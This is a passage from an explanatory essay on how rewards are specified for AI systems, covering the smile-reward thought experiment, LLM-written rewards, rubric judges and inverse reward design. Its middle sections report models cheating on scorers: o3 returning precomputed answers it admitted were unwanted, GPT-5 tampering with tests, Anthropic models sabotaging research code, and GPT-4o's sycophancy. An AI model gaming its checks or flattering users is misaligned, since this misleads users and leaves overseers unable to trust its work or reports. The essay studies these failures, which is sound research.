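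"Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?", a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point about averages. An AI could act nicely 95 per cent of the time for many reasons that would not lead to a good future. Bostrom, like Yudkowsky in his exchange with Hibbard, had predicted good behaviour from weaker systems. Such a system doesn't need to be pretending, because pleasing people in ordinary ways is the best it can do.

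Barnett's evidence therefore weakens the older argument without refuting it. It counts heavily against the idea that a machine must act for years on a crude, hand-written definition before it can understand a better one. Language models first learn about people, and developers then train them to act. Bensinger's objection about the order of events is much weaker for these models, but his distinction between knowing and caring still applies.

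### What a reward for smiles would teach

These arguments don't explain how a trained system develops one drive rather than another. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, raised this question in 2022 with a deliberately simple case. Someone watches an agent through a webcam and presses a reward button whenever its activities make them smile. Training continues until the agent is generally intelligent, and Turner asked what it would then try to do.

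Turner expects something to go wrong, but doubts that anyone knows what. He thinks two common predictions assume too much. Predicting that the agent would seize the reward button assumes that it values reward, and predicting that it would paralyse the person's face into a smile assumes that it values smiles.

One of the simplest training rules shows why. After an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and goes on to receive a return $G$, the rule changes the agent's parameters $\theta$ (theta) by

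$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small step size, and the last term is the change in parameters that would make the action more likely. The return determines how strongly training reinforces the action, but the policy $\pi_\theta$ takes only the state as input. If a joke led to a smile, the rule strengthens whatever produced the joke, which might be a habit of telling jokes when people are near. Some systems use a learned estimate of future reward to choose actions, but this estimate can also differ from the reward function in new situations.

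Turner therefore expects the agent to have a collection of drives, each triggered by particular situations and pushing towards something that went with reward in the past. He is 80 per cent confident that it is very hard to train an agent that, after reflecting on its values, would maximise only familiar quantities such as the number of happy people. He thinks the agent would probably care about odd quantities too, such as how often it has to look at a cube in a blue room.

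John Wentworth replied that training is more likely to find compact mechanisms, meaning those that depend on fewer parameters. If a network's parameters were simple switches, a mechanism that needs 100 of them set correctly would work in $2^{-100}$ of all possible settings. One that needs only 90 would work in 1,024 times as many. Wentworth argues that a general planner with a few simple goals needs fewer parameters than a long list of separate responses. Training also eliminates goals that do badly, so the surviving ones must agree almost perfectly with the reward during training. He doesn't predict that the goal will be smiles, since other simple quantities could fit just as well.

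The planner is more compact than a list of separate responses only if the training is varied enough. If a planner takes 5,000 parameters and each response takes 20, a list covering 100 situations is smaller than the planner, at 2,000 parameters, but a list covering 1,000 is larger, at 20,000. One participant made this point without the numbers, agreeing with Wentworth about training on a huge range of tasks and with Turner about training on smiles alone.

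Turner objected that searching for the best plan every time wastes computation that stored habits would save, and that people, the only known example of general intelligence, don't work that way. Others doubted that training favours short programs. Wentworth then dropped the word "search" and said he meant a routine that can work towards almost any goal it receives, and that might include habits, shortcuts and stored solutions. Turner replied that he had roughly the same thing in mind, so their disagreement had narrowed to how few and how simple the goals would be.

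Another participant argued that the order of learning would matter. Early on, an agent finds something that correlates with reward, such as people being in the kitchen, and comes to rely on it. A new strategy that does ten times better will replace the old one, but one that does only 1.1 times better may never be used enough to replace it. The agent could then keep an early approximation permanently, even after it has learned exactly what makes the person press the button.

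Turner's challenge weakens any confident prediction that a smile reward will produce paralysed faces. Several people replied that nobody had offered the example as a forecast, only as a case that current theory couldn't rule out. Turner's view is hardly more comforting for a family deciding whether to trust a robot, because they couldn't even say what goal the robot was pursuing.

### Models that know they have cheated

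Experiments on language models can now test part of this dispute. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. In June 2026 METR reported that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but warned that neither figure is robust. The gap suggests that many of the apparent successes on long tasks came from exploiting the scorer, but it doesn't show whether the model knew that people would object.

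METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) looked at whether a system that understands an instruction would follow its intended meaning. In one task, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a faster version of a program. Instead, it found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed and returned that. When METR asked o3 after such cheating whether it had followed the user's intentions, it answered "no" all ten times.

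This is close to Bensinger's distinction, since knowing that the exploit was unwanted was not enough to prevent it. Davis was right that machines would find it fairly easy to understand what people want, but wrong to suppose that it would then be fairly easy to make them comply. The result also counts against Loosemore's claim that ignoring such a mismatch would cripple a machine's intelligence, since o3 remained a capable programmer. It is more favorable to his proposed checking code. A model that reliably identifies its own exploit as unwanted when asked could presumably do so before acting, if its designers built in that check. But a correct answer afterwards doesn't prove that the model had considered the question when it acted.

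Some cheating may be less troubling because the instructions left open what the user wanted. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, examines this using programming tasks whose automatic tests contradict the written description. A model can pass only by ignoring the description or tampering with the tests. On one of the benchmark's two sets of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on most problems when the instructions were loosely worded, but on only about 1 per cent when they strictly told it to stop and report faulty tests. The improvement was much smaller on the other set, which used larger software projects.

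The first result supports Barnett, because plain words changed what the model did as well as what it could explain. It also suggests that "make the tests pass" was underspecified in the same way as "make us smile". Petersen's argument suggests a model would fill that gap with the programmer's obvious purpose. GPT-5 often didn't until someone spelled out that purpose, though Petersen had in mind a self-examining agent, not a chatbot doing a short task.

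The wording can also affect what a model learns from reward, as Anthropic found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging research code. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The reward favoured the same exploit in both cases, but the exploit seemed to fit a dishonest character in the first and one following instructions in the second.

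That is good evidence for Turner's view that a reward doesn't by itself determine what an agent comes to value. It also fits a suggestion from the 2022 discussion that rewarding a language model mostly selects which people in its training text it imitates. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* reports that unwanted characters of this sort have so far been the main practical difficulty in giving models the right drives. By contrast, its author now sees only a 1 to 5 per cent chance, down from 5 to 10, that training a model purely to predict text would produce an agent with its own aims.

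## Rewards written by language models from a verbal description

A language model that can explain what people mean by "make us smile" could also help write the reward function. Someone describes the goal in ordinary words, the model turns the description into numerical rewards, and reinforcement learning trains an agent on them. Researchers have done this in four main ways: the model writes reward code, compares pairs of outcomes, scores pictures against a text, or grades answers against written criteria. The methods differ in how they settle what the description leaves open.

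### Reward code

The programmer can give a language model the description, along with a list of what the robot can measure, and ask for a function. For "make us smile, but don't annoy the neighbours", the model might return this:

```
def reward(evening):
    return evening.smile_minutes - 5 * evening.complaints
```

The language model added the 5, which isn't in the instruction, and wrote the function to measure minutes of smiling instead of counting smiles. Both presumably came from patterns in the code and text it was trained on. The family can at least read the function and object to the 5, but only if one of them knows Python and can guess what a robot would do when a complaint cancels out only five minutes of smiling.

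Language to Rewards and Eureka, both from 2023, are early methods of this kind. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill explain in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) that such methods typically run the code, observe what the agent does, and then refine the function. This can reveal a bad guess about the 5, but only where trial runs are safe and use few resources.

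### Labels for pairs of outcomes

A programmer can also ask the model which of two outcomes fits the description better, collect many answers, and fit a reward function to them. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) did this for NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters and sees short messages such as "The door opens." Llama 2, a language model from Meta, read pairs of these messages and chose the one that suggested better play, or neither. The researchers then trained a small network to give each message a reward that matched the choices. They used the formula that Gölz and colleagues apply to people's choices, with rewards in place of utilities and $\beta$ set to 1. Under this formula, if one message has a reward of 2 and another has 0, Llama 2 should prefer the first about 88 per cent of the time.

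Llama 2's choices determined what counted as good play, but the researchers made other decisions about the reward. They ignored messages with low rewards and reduced the reward for a message each time it reappeared in the same game. An agent that kept opening doors would therefore earn less each time, whereas the household robot earned as much for its sixtieth tease as for its first.

An agent trained only on Motif's reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. The wording of the description had a large effect. When Klissarov and colleagues told Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximise their gold, the resulting agent collected about twice as much gold as one trained without that instruction.

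### The hallucinated Oracle

In one task, the game software gave the agent a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. Klissarov and colleagues added this reward to Motif's, and the agent succeeded in about 30 per cent of games. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations.

But the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns, then met a yellow mould, a monster that contains a hallucinogen, and killed and ate it. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees each monster as a randomly changing character. The agent stayed close to a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the Oracle, and the software marked the task complete. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the software checked only whether an Oracle symbol was next to the agent and didn't account for hallucination.

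The faulty check was part of the game, so Llama 2's labels did not directly cause the problem. Yet an agent trained on the game's reward alone never found the trick. Klissarov and colleagues argue that Motif's reward gave the agent new abilities, which it used to exploit the check. They call this misalignment by composition, in which combining two rewards leads to bad behaviour even though each leads to acceptable behaviour on its own.

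When the researchers reworded Llama 2's prompt without changing its meaning much, the new agent went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. Neither wording mentioned hallucination, and nobody could have predicted from the two prompts which agent would cheat.

### Preferences about imagined outcomes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification) for tasks where trial runs are expensive or dangerous, such as setting insulin doses. The system produces a reward function without running an agent.

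The method begins with a conversation between two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They discuss what people might want from the task, keep the objectives that can be measured with the available data, and write each one as a short Python function, called a feature. For a pandemic policy, the features might be the share of people who are critically ill, the strictness of the lockdown and the hospital capacity. The models also guess the range of values each feature could take.

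EARS then makes up outcomes by picking values from these ranges and asks a labeller which of two outcomes is better. The labeller can be a person or a language model that has read a description of the goal. The final reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights fitted to the labeller's answers.

For the household robot, the reward might be minutes of smiling minus $k$ for each complaint. Suppose the labeller prefers 20 minutes and no complaints to 40 minutes and one complaint. Then $k$ must be more than 20. If the labeller also prefers 50 minutes and one complaint to 20 minutes and none, $k$ must be less than 30. Asking the labeller to compare 30 minutes and one complaint with 20 minutes and none would add no information, because any $k$ above 20 already makes the first option worse. EARS therefore looks for pairs that would be ranked differently under the remaining candidate weights.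 Each pair also differs in only one or two features, which the researchers expected to make it easier to judge. Some of the imagined evenings may be impossible, but the answers still narrow down the weights.

The researchers tested EARS on the pandemic, blood glucose and traffic simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, with two true reward functions for each simulation. They had a language model write two descriptions of each true reward. For the privileged description, the model had access to the reward's code and could state the exact trade-offs. The realistic description was meant to resemble what a careful person might write.

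One of the pandemic rewards includes a penalty for tightening restrictions when hardly anyone is infected. Under the formula, tightening them once when nobody is infected carries the same penalty as 100 steps of the strictest lockdown, in a simulation that lasts 192 steps. A reader could work this out from the figures in the privileged description, but not from the realistic description, where the instruction is to be "very hesitant".

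To measure success, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ranked 500 simulated runs by the learned reward and by the true reward, then compared the two rankings. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, a score of 0.27 means the rankings agree on about 64 per cent of pairs of runs, and 0.85 means they agree on more than 92 per cent. The table compares EARS, using a language model as the labeller, with direct prompting, in which a model reads the same description and writes the reward code.

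| True reward | Realistic: direct prompting | Realistic: EARS | Privileged: direct prompting | Privileged: EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, putting health first | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, putting cost first | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Pandemic, without the penalty for early tightening | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Traffic, average speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

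Direct prompting did well when the goal was simple. A model given the phrase "average velocity" could write code for it, and its score rose from 0.67 with no description to 1.00 with the privileged one. But a longer description didn't always help. For the health-first insulin reward, direct prompting scored 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the realistic one and 0.21 with the privileged one, and these differences are within the margin of error. Even the privileged description gave no formula for the "non-linear transformation" of blood glucose, so the model had to invent one.

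With the realistic description, EARS did worse in one of the traffic tests than direct prompting, which itself scored only 0.27. The true reward combined speed, safe gaps between cars and smooth acceleration, and dropped to zero after a collision. The researchers don't explain why EARS did worse. One possible reason is that the true reward gave unsafe gaps a tenth of the weight of the other terms. The description stressed safety and asked for "a sweet spot" between the goals, so a sensible labeller would probably have given unsafe gaps more weight. But with the privileged description, which stated the correct weights, EARS still scored only 0.20, compared with 0.17 for direct prompting. A weighted sum of features may also be a poor way to represent a reward that drops to zero after a collision.

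With EARS, the two models' conversation determines which features can affect the reward. A feature they leave out has no weight, whatever the labeller prefers. The labeller then decides the trade-offs between the included features. In the language tests, versions of Gemini 3 filled both roles, and no person answered any questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people could make sense of imagined outcomes.

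They also didn't train any agents on the finished rewards, because that would have been too expensive. The 500 runs came from agents at various stages of training on the true reward, so they probably don't include the tricks that an agent trained on the learned reward might discover. Pan and colleagues had found reward hacking in the same simulations even where the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated. A score of 0.85 is therefore good evidence that EARS recovered much of what the description meant, but weaker evidence that the reward is safe to optimise.

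### Pictures scored against a text

The household robot sees camera frames, and a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, can score them directly. In one common design, used in OpenAI's CLIP (2021), one network turns a picture into a list of numbers and another turns a text into a list of the same length. Training on captioned pictures makes the two lists similar when the caption fits. If $u$ is the list for a camera frame and $v$ is the list for the description, the reward can be the cosine of the angle between them:

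$$r = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The programmer types "a happy family at home", and a model trained on captioned pictures scores every frame against that description, so nobody has to write `smile_score`. What counts as "happy" depends on the captions people gave the training pictures. Many pictures with captions like that are probably posed, so an evening of posing for photographs might score very well.

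The wording affects the reward here too, because "people laughing" and "people enjoying themselves" produce different lists. The lists are much harder to inspect than code, and nobody can tell from them how much the grandfather's smile counts compared with his granddaughter's. The programmer still has to decide how to combine the scores of different frames.

### How "helpful" becomes a number

Companies that train chatbots start from a word like "helpful", which is no easier to code than "happy". They can turn it into a rating by asking people to compare answers or click a thumbs-up. Each rater then decides what "helpful" means, and the click doesn't record whether the answer was correct, kind or quick.

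They can also break the word down into a rubric, with separate criteria for each question. A judge model reads the answer and marks each criterion as met or not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, negative for something the answer should avoid, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. A rubric for "make us smile" might assign a weight of 5 to telling a joke, 3 to mentioning something the family did today, and −2 to mocking anyone present. A reply with a harmless joke and nothing about the day scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7, where the 2 is for mocking nobody. An empty reply also earns that 2, so it scores 0.2.

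Whoever writes the rubric decides which criteria matter and how much, and the judge decides whether the answer meets them. A language model may do both. The main experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics that another project had generated automatically.

Constitutional AI, introduced by Anthropic in 2022, uses more general principles. According to *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), its reinforcement learning stage gives a judge model two answers and a randomly chosen principle, such as to prefer what "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely say. The judge picks the answer that better fits the principle, and these choices train the chatbot. The principle's writers didn't define "wise", so the judge has to interpret it for every pair. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes a warning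 from the method's researchers that a principle such as "good for humanity" leaves its interpretation to the AI system, and that the interpretation will depend on culture, language and era.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings can also come from the public. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the rollout.

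The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how adding a reward can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a reward based on users' clicks scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the click reward has a weight of $w$ and the main signal has $1 - w$, the honest answer's combined score is higher by $0.2(1 - w) - 0.4w$, or $0.2 - 0.6w$. When $w$ is above a third, this difference is negative and training favours the flattering answer, even though the main signal still scores the honest one higher.

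The thumbs data may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have contributed to the problem. This resembles the hallucinated Oracle, and Klissarov and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that misalignment by composition might also occur in chatbots.

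OpenAI's Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the company had no test for it before launch. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A click right after an answer records whether the answer pleased the user, but someone who acts on a flattering answer may not regret it until days later.

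### Answers that satisfy the rubric

A rubric could have included "does not flatter the user", but rubrics can be exploited too. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions, using rewards from either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 training steps, three leading models checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. The researchers counted a mark as wrong only if all three rejected it.

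| Judge used in training | Medical: new marks that were wrong | Science: new marks that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge made about seven times as many such mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds. The most common, about a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. If the household's rubric asked for a joke and a question about someone's day, a joke alone might pass. The judges also gave credit for things an answer only implied, or for being roughly on topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related fault, "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high score to empty assurances or generic safety advice when the required content is missing.

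A better judge couldn't fix flaws in the rubric itself. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three leading models compared answers from before and after training. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when given the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4 per cent without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

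Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the balance of the criteria is responsible. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could be misleading or long-winded. The family has the same difficulty with the sixth decision in "make us smile", which is what else must be preserved.

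The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and the researchers trained only one model per setting. They also relied on language models to judge overall quality, so patients might prefer the longer answers. On HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end of training. But those rubrics also mostly reward answers for what they include, and once again, judges who didn't see the rubrics preferred the original model.

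There are several partial remedies. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out some of the criteria at random at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training. They had the model write answers with the rubric, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without it. With the weak judge, this likelihood stopped rising at about the time the real improvement ended, while the judge's scores kept rising.

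### One principle, several readings

All these figures assume that each criterion has a correct verdict. With broader principles, capable judges often disagree about what the words require. He and colleagues took 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and had five open language models decide whether chatbot answers from real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to reach a unanimous verdict in more than half of the cases. For two rules, one about recognising a right to equality and the other about desiring only humanity's benefit, they failed to do so in over 85 per cent of cases. Five judges deciding by coin toss would fail to be unanimous about 94 per cent of the time.

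Part of the disagreement may come from applying irrelevant rules. An answer about mending a printer doesn't "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", so a strict judge would fail it and a lenient one would pass it. He and colleagues point out that constitutional methods don't explicitly check whether a rule applies. They had also changed the rules from comparisons ("choose the response that most supports...") into requirements ("your response must support..."). Judges might agree more often if they only had to choose between two answers.

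The same problem affects documents that companies use today. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three leading models check 5,000 answers against OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and o3 35.5 per cent, so Claude and o3 must have disagreed on at least 630 answers. Agreement among the three models was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements arose because the models interpreted the principles differently, such as whether an answer that deliberately leaves out some facts is still factual.

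Judges agree much more on some tasks. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four judge models ranked other models on legal work in almost the same order, with a concordance of 0.984 out of 1. But a ranking combines many answers, so disagreements about single answers can cancel out, whereas training rewards each answer separately. Agreement also depends on the type of criterion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that models agreed with people 88 per cent as much as people agreed with each other when the rubric asked for something verifiable, but only 58 and 66 per cent as much on two subjective rubrics.

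Rewording a rule can remove most of the disagreement about how to apply it. He and colleagues revised a rule that an answer must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version said that an answer must not "promote or condone" them, and a measure of disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027. An answer about a printer now passes easily, but the chatbot no longer has to object when a user praises torture. Whether that matters depends on what the rule was meant to achieve. Most people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. The low figure comes from one model following twelve different instructions on how to interpret rules, so it doesn't show that different models would agree.

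Agreement among judges also doesn't mean that they understand the principle as people do. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model rewrote the parts of a rubric that five judges disagreed about most. On a set of text summaries, the judges' agreement with each other then rose by 0.069, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with the human raters did not improve.

Sometimes a verbal description doesn't determine the score. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) looked at essays from the Thai bar exam, where human examiners and language models agreed on which legal citation a candidate had left out. They still gave different marks because the marking rules didn't cover that kind of omission. The rules allowed one examiner to be consistently strict, two to be generous, and the models to fall in between.

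People who grade together can also share unwritten conventions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives the example of English learners' essays, which human raters may judge against other learners' essays. A model given only the rubric and one essay can't make that comparison, however carefully it reads the rubric.

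## Inferring or asking what the words left open

A model that knew which other essays the human raters had in mind could apply their rubric more like they do. Knowing what people had in mind can also help a machine interpret a reward function or an instruction. The machine treats what people wrote or said as evidence about what they want, and keeps track of how much that evidence leaves open. It can then act cautiously, ask a question or look for the missing information.

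### The reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects the robot to meet only grass and dirt, so her reward function covers only those and the target. If the robot later comes to lava, the function has no sensible value for it, and the robot may drive into it.

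Alice's function worked well in the places she had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore propose that the robot should treat it as an observation about what she wants, made with those places in mind. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if, in the training environment, it leads to behaviour she really values. The robot then works backwards from the function to the goal:

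$$P(w^* \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde{\phi})}{Z(w^*)}\, P(w^*)$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ are the weights in the reward function Alice wrote, $w^*$ are the weights in the true reward, and $\tilde{M}$ is the training environment. The list $\tilde{\phi}$ describes what the robot would do there if it followed her function, such as how many squares of each terrain it would cross, so $w^* \cdot \tilde{\phi}$ is how much Alice would value that behaviour. $Z(w^*)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every function she could have written, so the fraction is the probability that she would write this one. $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing reward functions, and $P(w^*)$ is what the robot believed about the true weights before it saw her function.

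Suppose the training map offers two routes to the target, six squares of dirt or a four-square shortcut over grass, and Alice's function sends the robot along the dirt. The robot considers two possibilities, either that every square costs her 1 or that dirt costs her 1 and grass costs her 3. Suppose also that she could have written only two functions, one for each route. With $\beta$ at 1, she would almost always choose the dirt route if grass costs 3, but only 12 per cent of the time if it costs 1. A robot that initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be 89 per cent sure that grass costs 3. If it thinks Alice is more careless and sets $\beta$ to 0.5, it should be 78 per cent sure.

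The robot learns nothing about lava in this way. No route on the training map crosses any, so the entry for lava in $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero, and the formula multiplies every possible lava weight by zero. If the robot thought there was a 5 per cent chance that each square of lava lowers the true reward by 50, it still thinks so after reading Alice's function, whatever number the function returns for lava.

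The household robot could read its three-line program in the same way. Suppose the programmer tested the program in a room with no posters. The program rewards a grin on a poster, but one that ignored posters would have led to the same behaviour in the tests. The poster's high score is therefore not evidence that the family wants posters, so the robot can be unsure about them even if nobody has listed them as an exception.

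### Planning for the worst case

Uncertainty about lava helps only if it changes what the robot does. Suppose the robot can now reach the target over eight squares of dirt, or over three squares of dirt and one of lava. It assigns a 95 per cent chance that lava carries a penalty of 1, like dirt, and a 5 per cent chance that the penalty is 50. The average penalty for the lava square is then 3.45, which makes the shorter route's total 6.45, compared with 8 for the dirt route. A robot that minimises the average penalty therefore drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning with the average is the same as planning with one fixed reward function, which discards the uncertainty the robot has just worked out.

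The robot draws a sample of possible reward functions and chooses the route with the highest worst-case reward across them. In the example, the short cut could bring a penalty of 53 and the dirt path brings a certain penalty of 8, so the robot takes the dirt path. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little from one likely reward function to another.

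The experiments used grid maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps added 5 per cent lava. The cautious robot crossed lava far less often than one that took Alice's function literally. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided the lava when Alice's function worked directly on those numbers. All the methods did worse when she first trained a classifier to label every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava square as the target. A household robot that kept only `smile_score` and discarded the picture would have the same difficulty, because it could not tell a poster from a person by the score alone.

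Another test used two sensors that agreed in training but disagreed on some new squares, which one read as grass and the other as the target. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised. Similarly, a robot that had only seen its family smiling by lamplight would choose an evening with both smiles and lamps, and would never learn that the lamps don't matter.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot's caution makes it avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. How cautious it is depends on what it compares each plan with. If doing nothing always scores zero, the household robot will tell a joke only if every reward function it considers rates the joke above silence. On the grid maps, comparing plans with the robot's usual behaviour in training worked best. The researchers attribute this to the test maps being so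 similar to the training map.

The method also fails if nothing like the true reward is among the possibilities the robot considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that records terrain as amounts of red, green and blue. Probably no weighting of those three numbers would match what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the set of possible true rewards can differ from the set of functions a designer could have written, so the robot can consider goals that Alice had no means of coding, as long as someone includes them among the possibilities.

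### Literal and pragmatic listeners

People interpret each other's sentences in much the same way. If someone says "I ate some of the cookies", most listeners conclude that there are cookies left, although the sentence would also be true if there were none. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, use this example to introduce a theory that distinguishes two kinds of listener. A literal listener rules out only what the words exclude. A pragmatic listener also asks why the speaker chose those words instead of others:

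$$P(\text{meaning} \mid \text{words}) \propto P(\text{words} \mid \text{meaning})\, P(\text{meaning})$$

Suppose a speaker is equally likely to have eaten all the cookies or only some of them. "Some" fits both cases, so a literal listener who hears it stays at 50 per cent, while one who hears "all" becomes certain that she ate them all. Suppose also that the speaker chooses words in proportion to how strongly they would make a literal listener believe the truth. She would then say "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third if she had eaten everything, but always "some" if she had left a few. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" should therefore be 75 per cent sure that there are cookies left.

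For "make us smile", suppose the robot considers three goals. The percentages are invented for illustration.

| Goal | Before the request | Chance of saying "make us smile" with this goal | After the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be amused this evening | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| To look cheerful in a photograph | 30% | 12% | 9% |
| To have smiling faces by any means | 10% | 4% | 1% |

The words fit all three goals, so a literal listener leaves their probabilities at 60, 30 and 10 per cent. A pragmatic listener also considers that people who wanted a photograph would usually mention it, and that people who cared only about the position of their mouths would probably say something odder.

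These conclusions depend on how accurate the robot's assumptions are about the way the family talks. If everyone is already lined up in front of a camera, nobody needs to mention the photograph. The chance of hearing "make us smile" from a family that wants one might then be 60 per cent instead of 12, which would raise the probability of that goal from 9 to 33 per cent. If the speaker is a small child repeating a phrase from an advertisement, the words are no evidence about which goal is right, and the robot should return to its original probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent.

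A pragmatic listener can also read too much into silence. The family never said "but don't paralyse our faces", and a listener might reason that they would have said so if they minded. But people rule out only the possibilities they think of, and the family was thinking of a robot that tells jokes. Their silence about paralysis, like Alice's about lava, shouldn't change what the robot already believed, which is presumably that people would hate having their faces paralysed.

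### Advice for mushroom pickers

Sumers and colleagues tested pragmatic listening in a mushroom-picking game. Each mushroom's value was the sum of the values of its features, such as being green or spotted. Participants played guides who knew these values and advised tourists who didn't. They could either instruct tourists to pick a particular mushroom or describe a feature's value, for example by saying that spotted mushrooms are worth 1 point.

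The better choice depends on how long the tourist will be alone. An instruction is ideal for the patch of mushrooms in front of the guide, but may be no use at the next patch. A description carries over. Sumers and colleagues model a guide who expects the tourist to make $H$ choices as giving this value to an utterance:

$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}$$

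$U_{\text{present}}$ is the number of points the tourist is expected to earn at the current patch after hearing the utterance, and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average for patches the guide can't see. The current patch gets all the weight when $H$ is 1 and a quarter of it when $H$ is 4.

The researchers kept the answers of 99 participants, who gave 2,772 pieces of advice. As the model predicted, participants mostly chose instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more. The researchers then gave the advice to several simulated listeners and calculated how many points each would average at unknown patches, where perfect choices would average 1.75.

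| Listener | Average points at unknown patches |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, assuming one fixed value of $H$ | 0.83 or 0.91, depending on the value |
| Pragmatic, knowing the true $H$ | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, working out $H$ from the advice | 0.94 |

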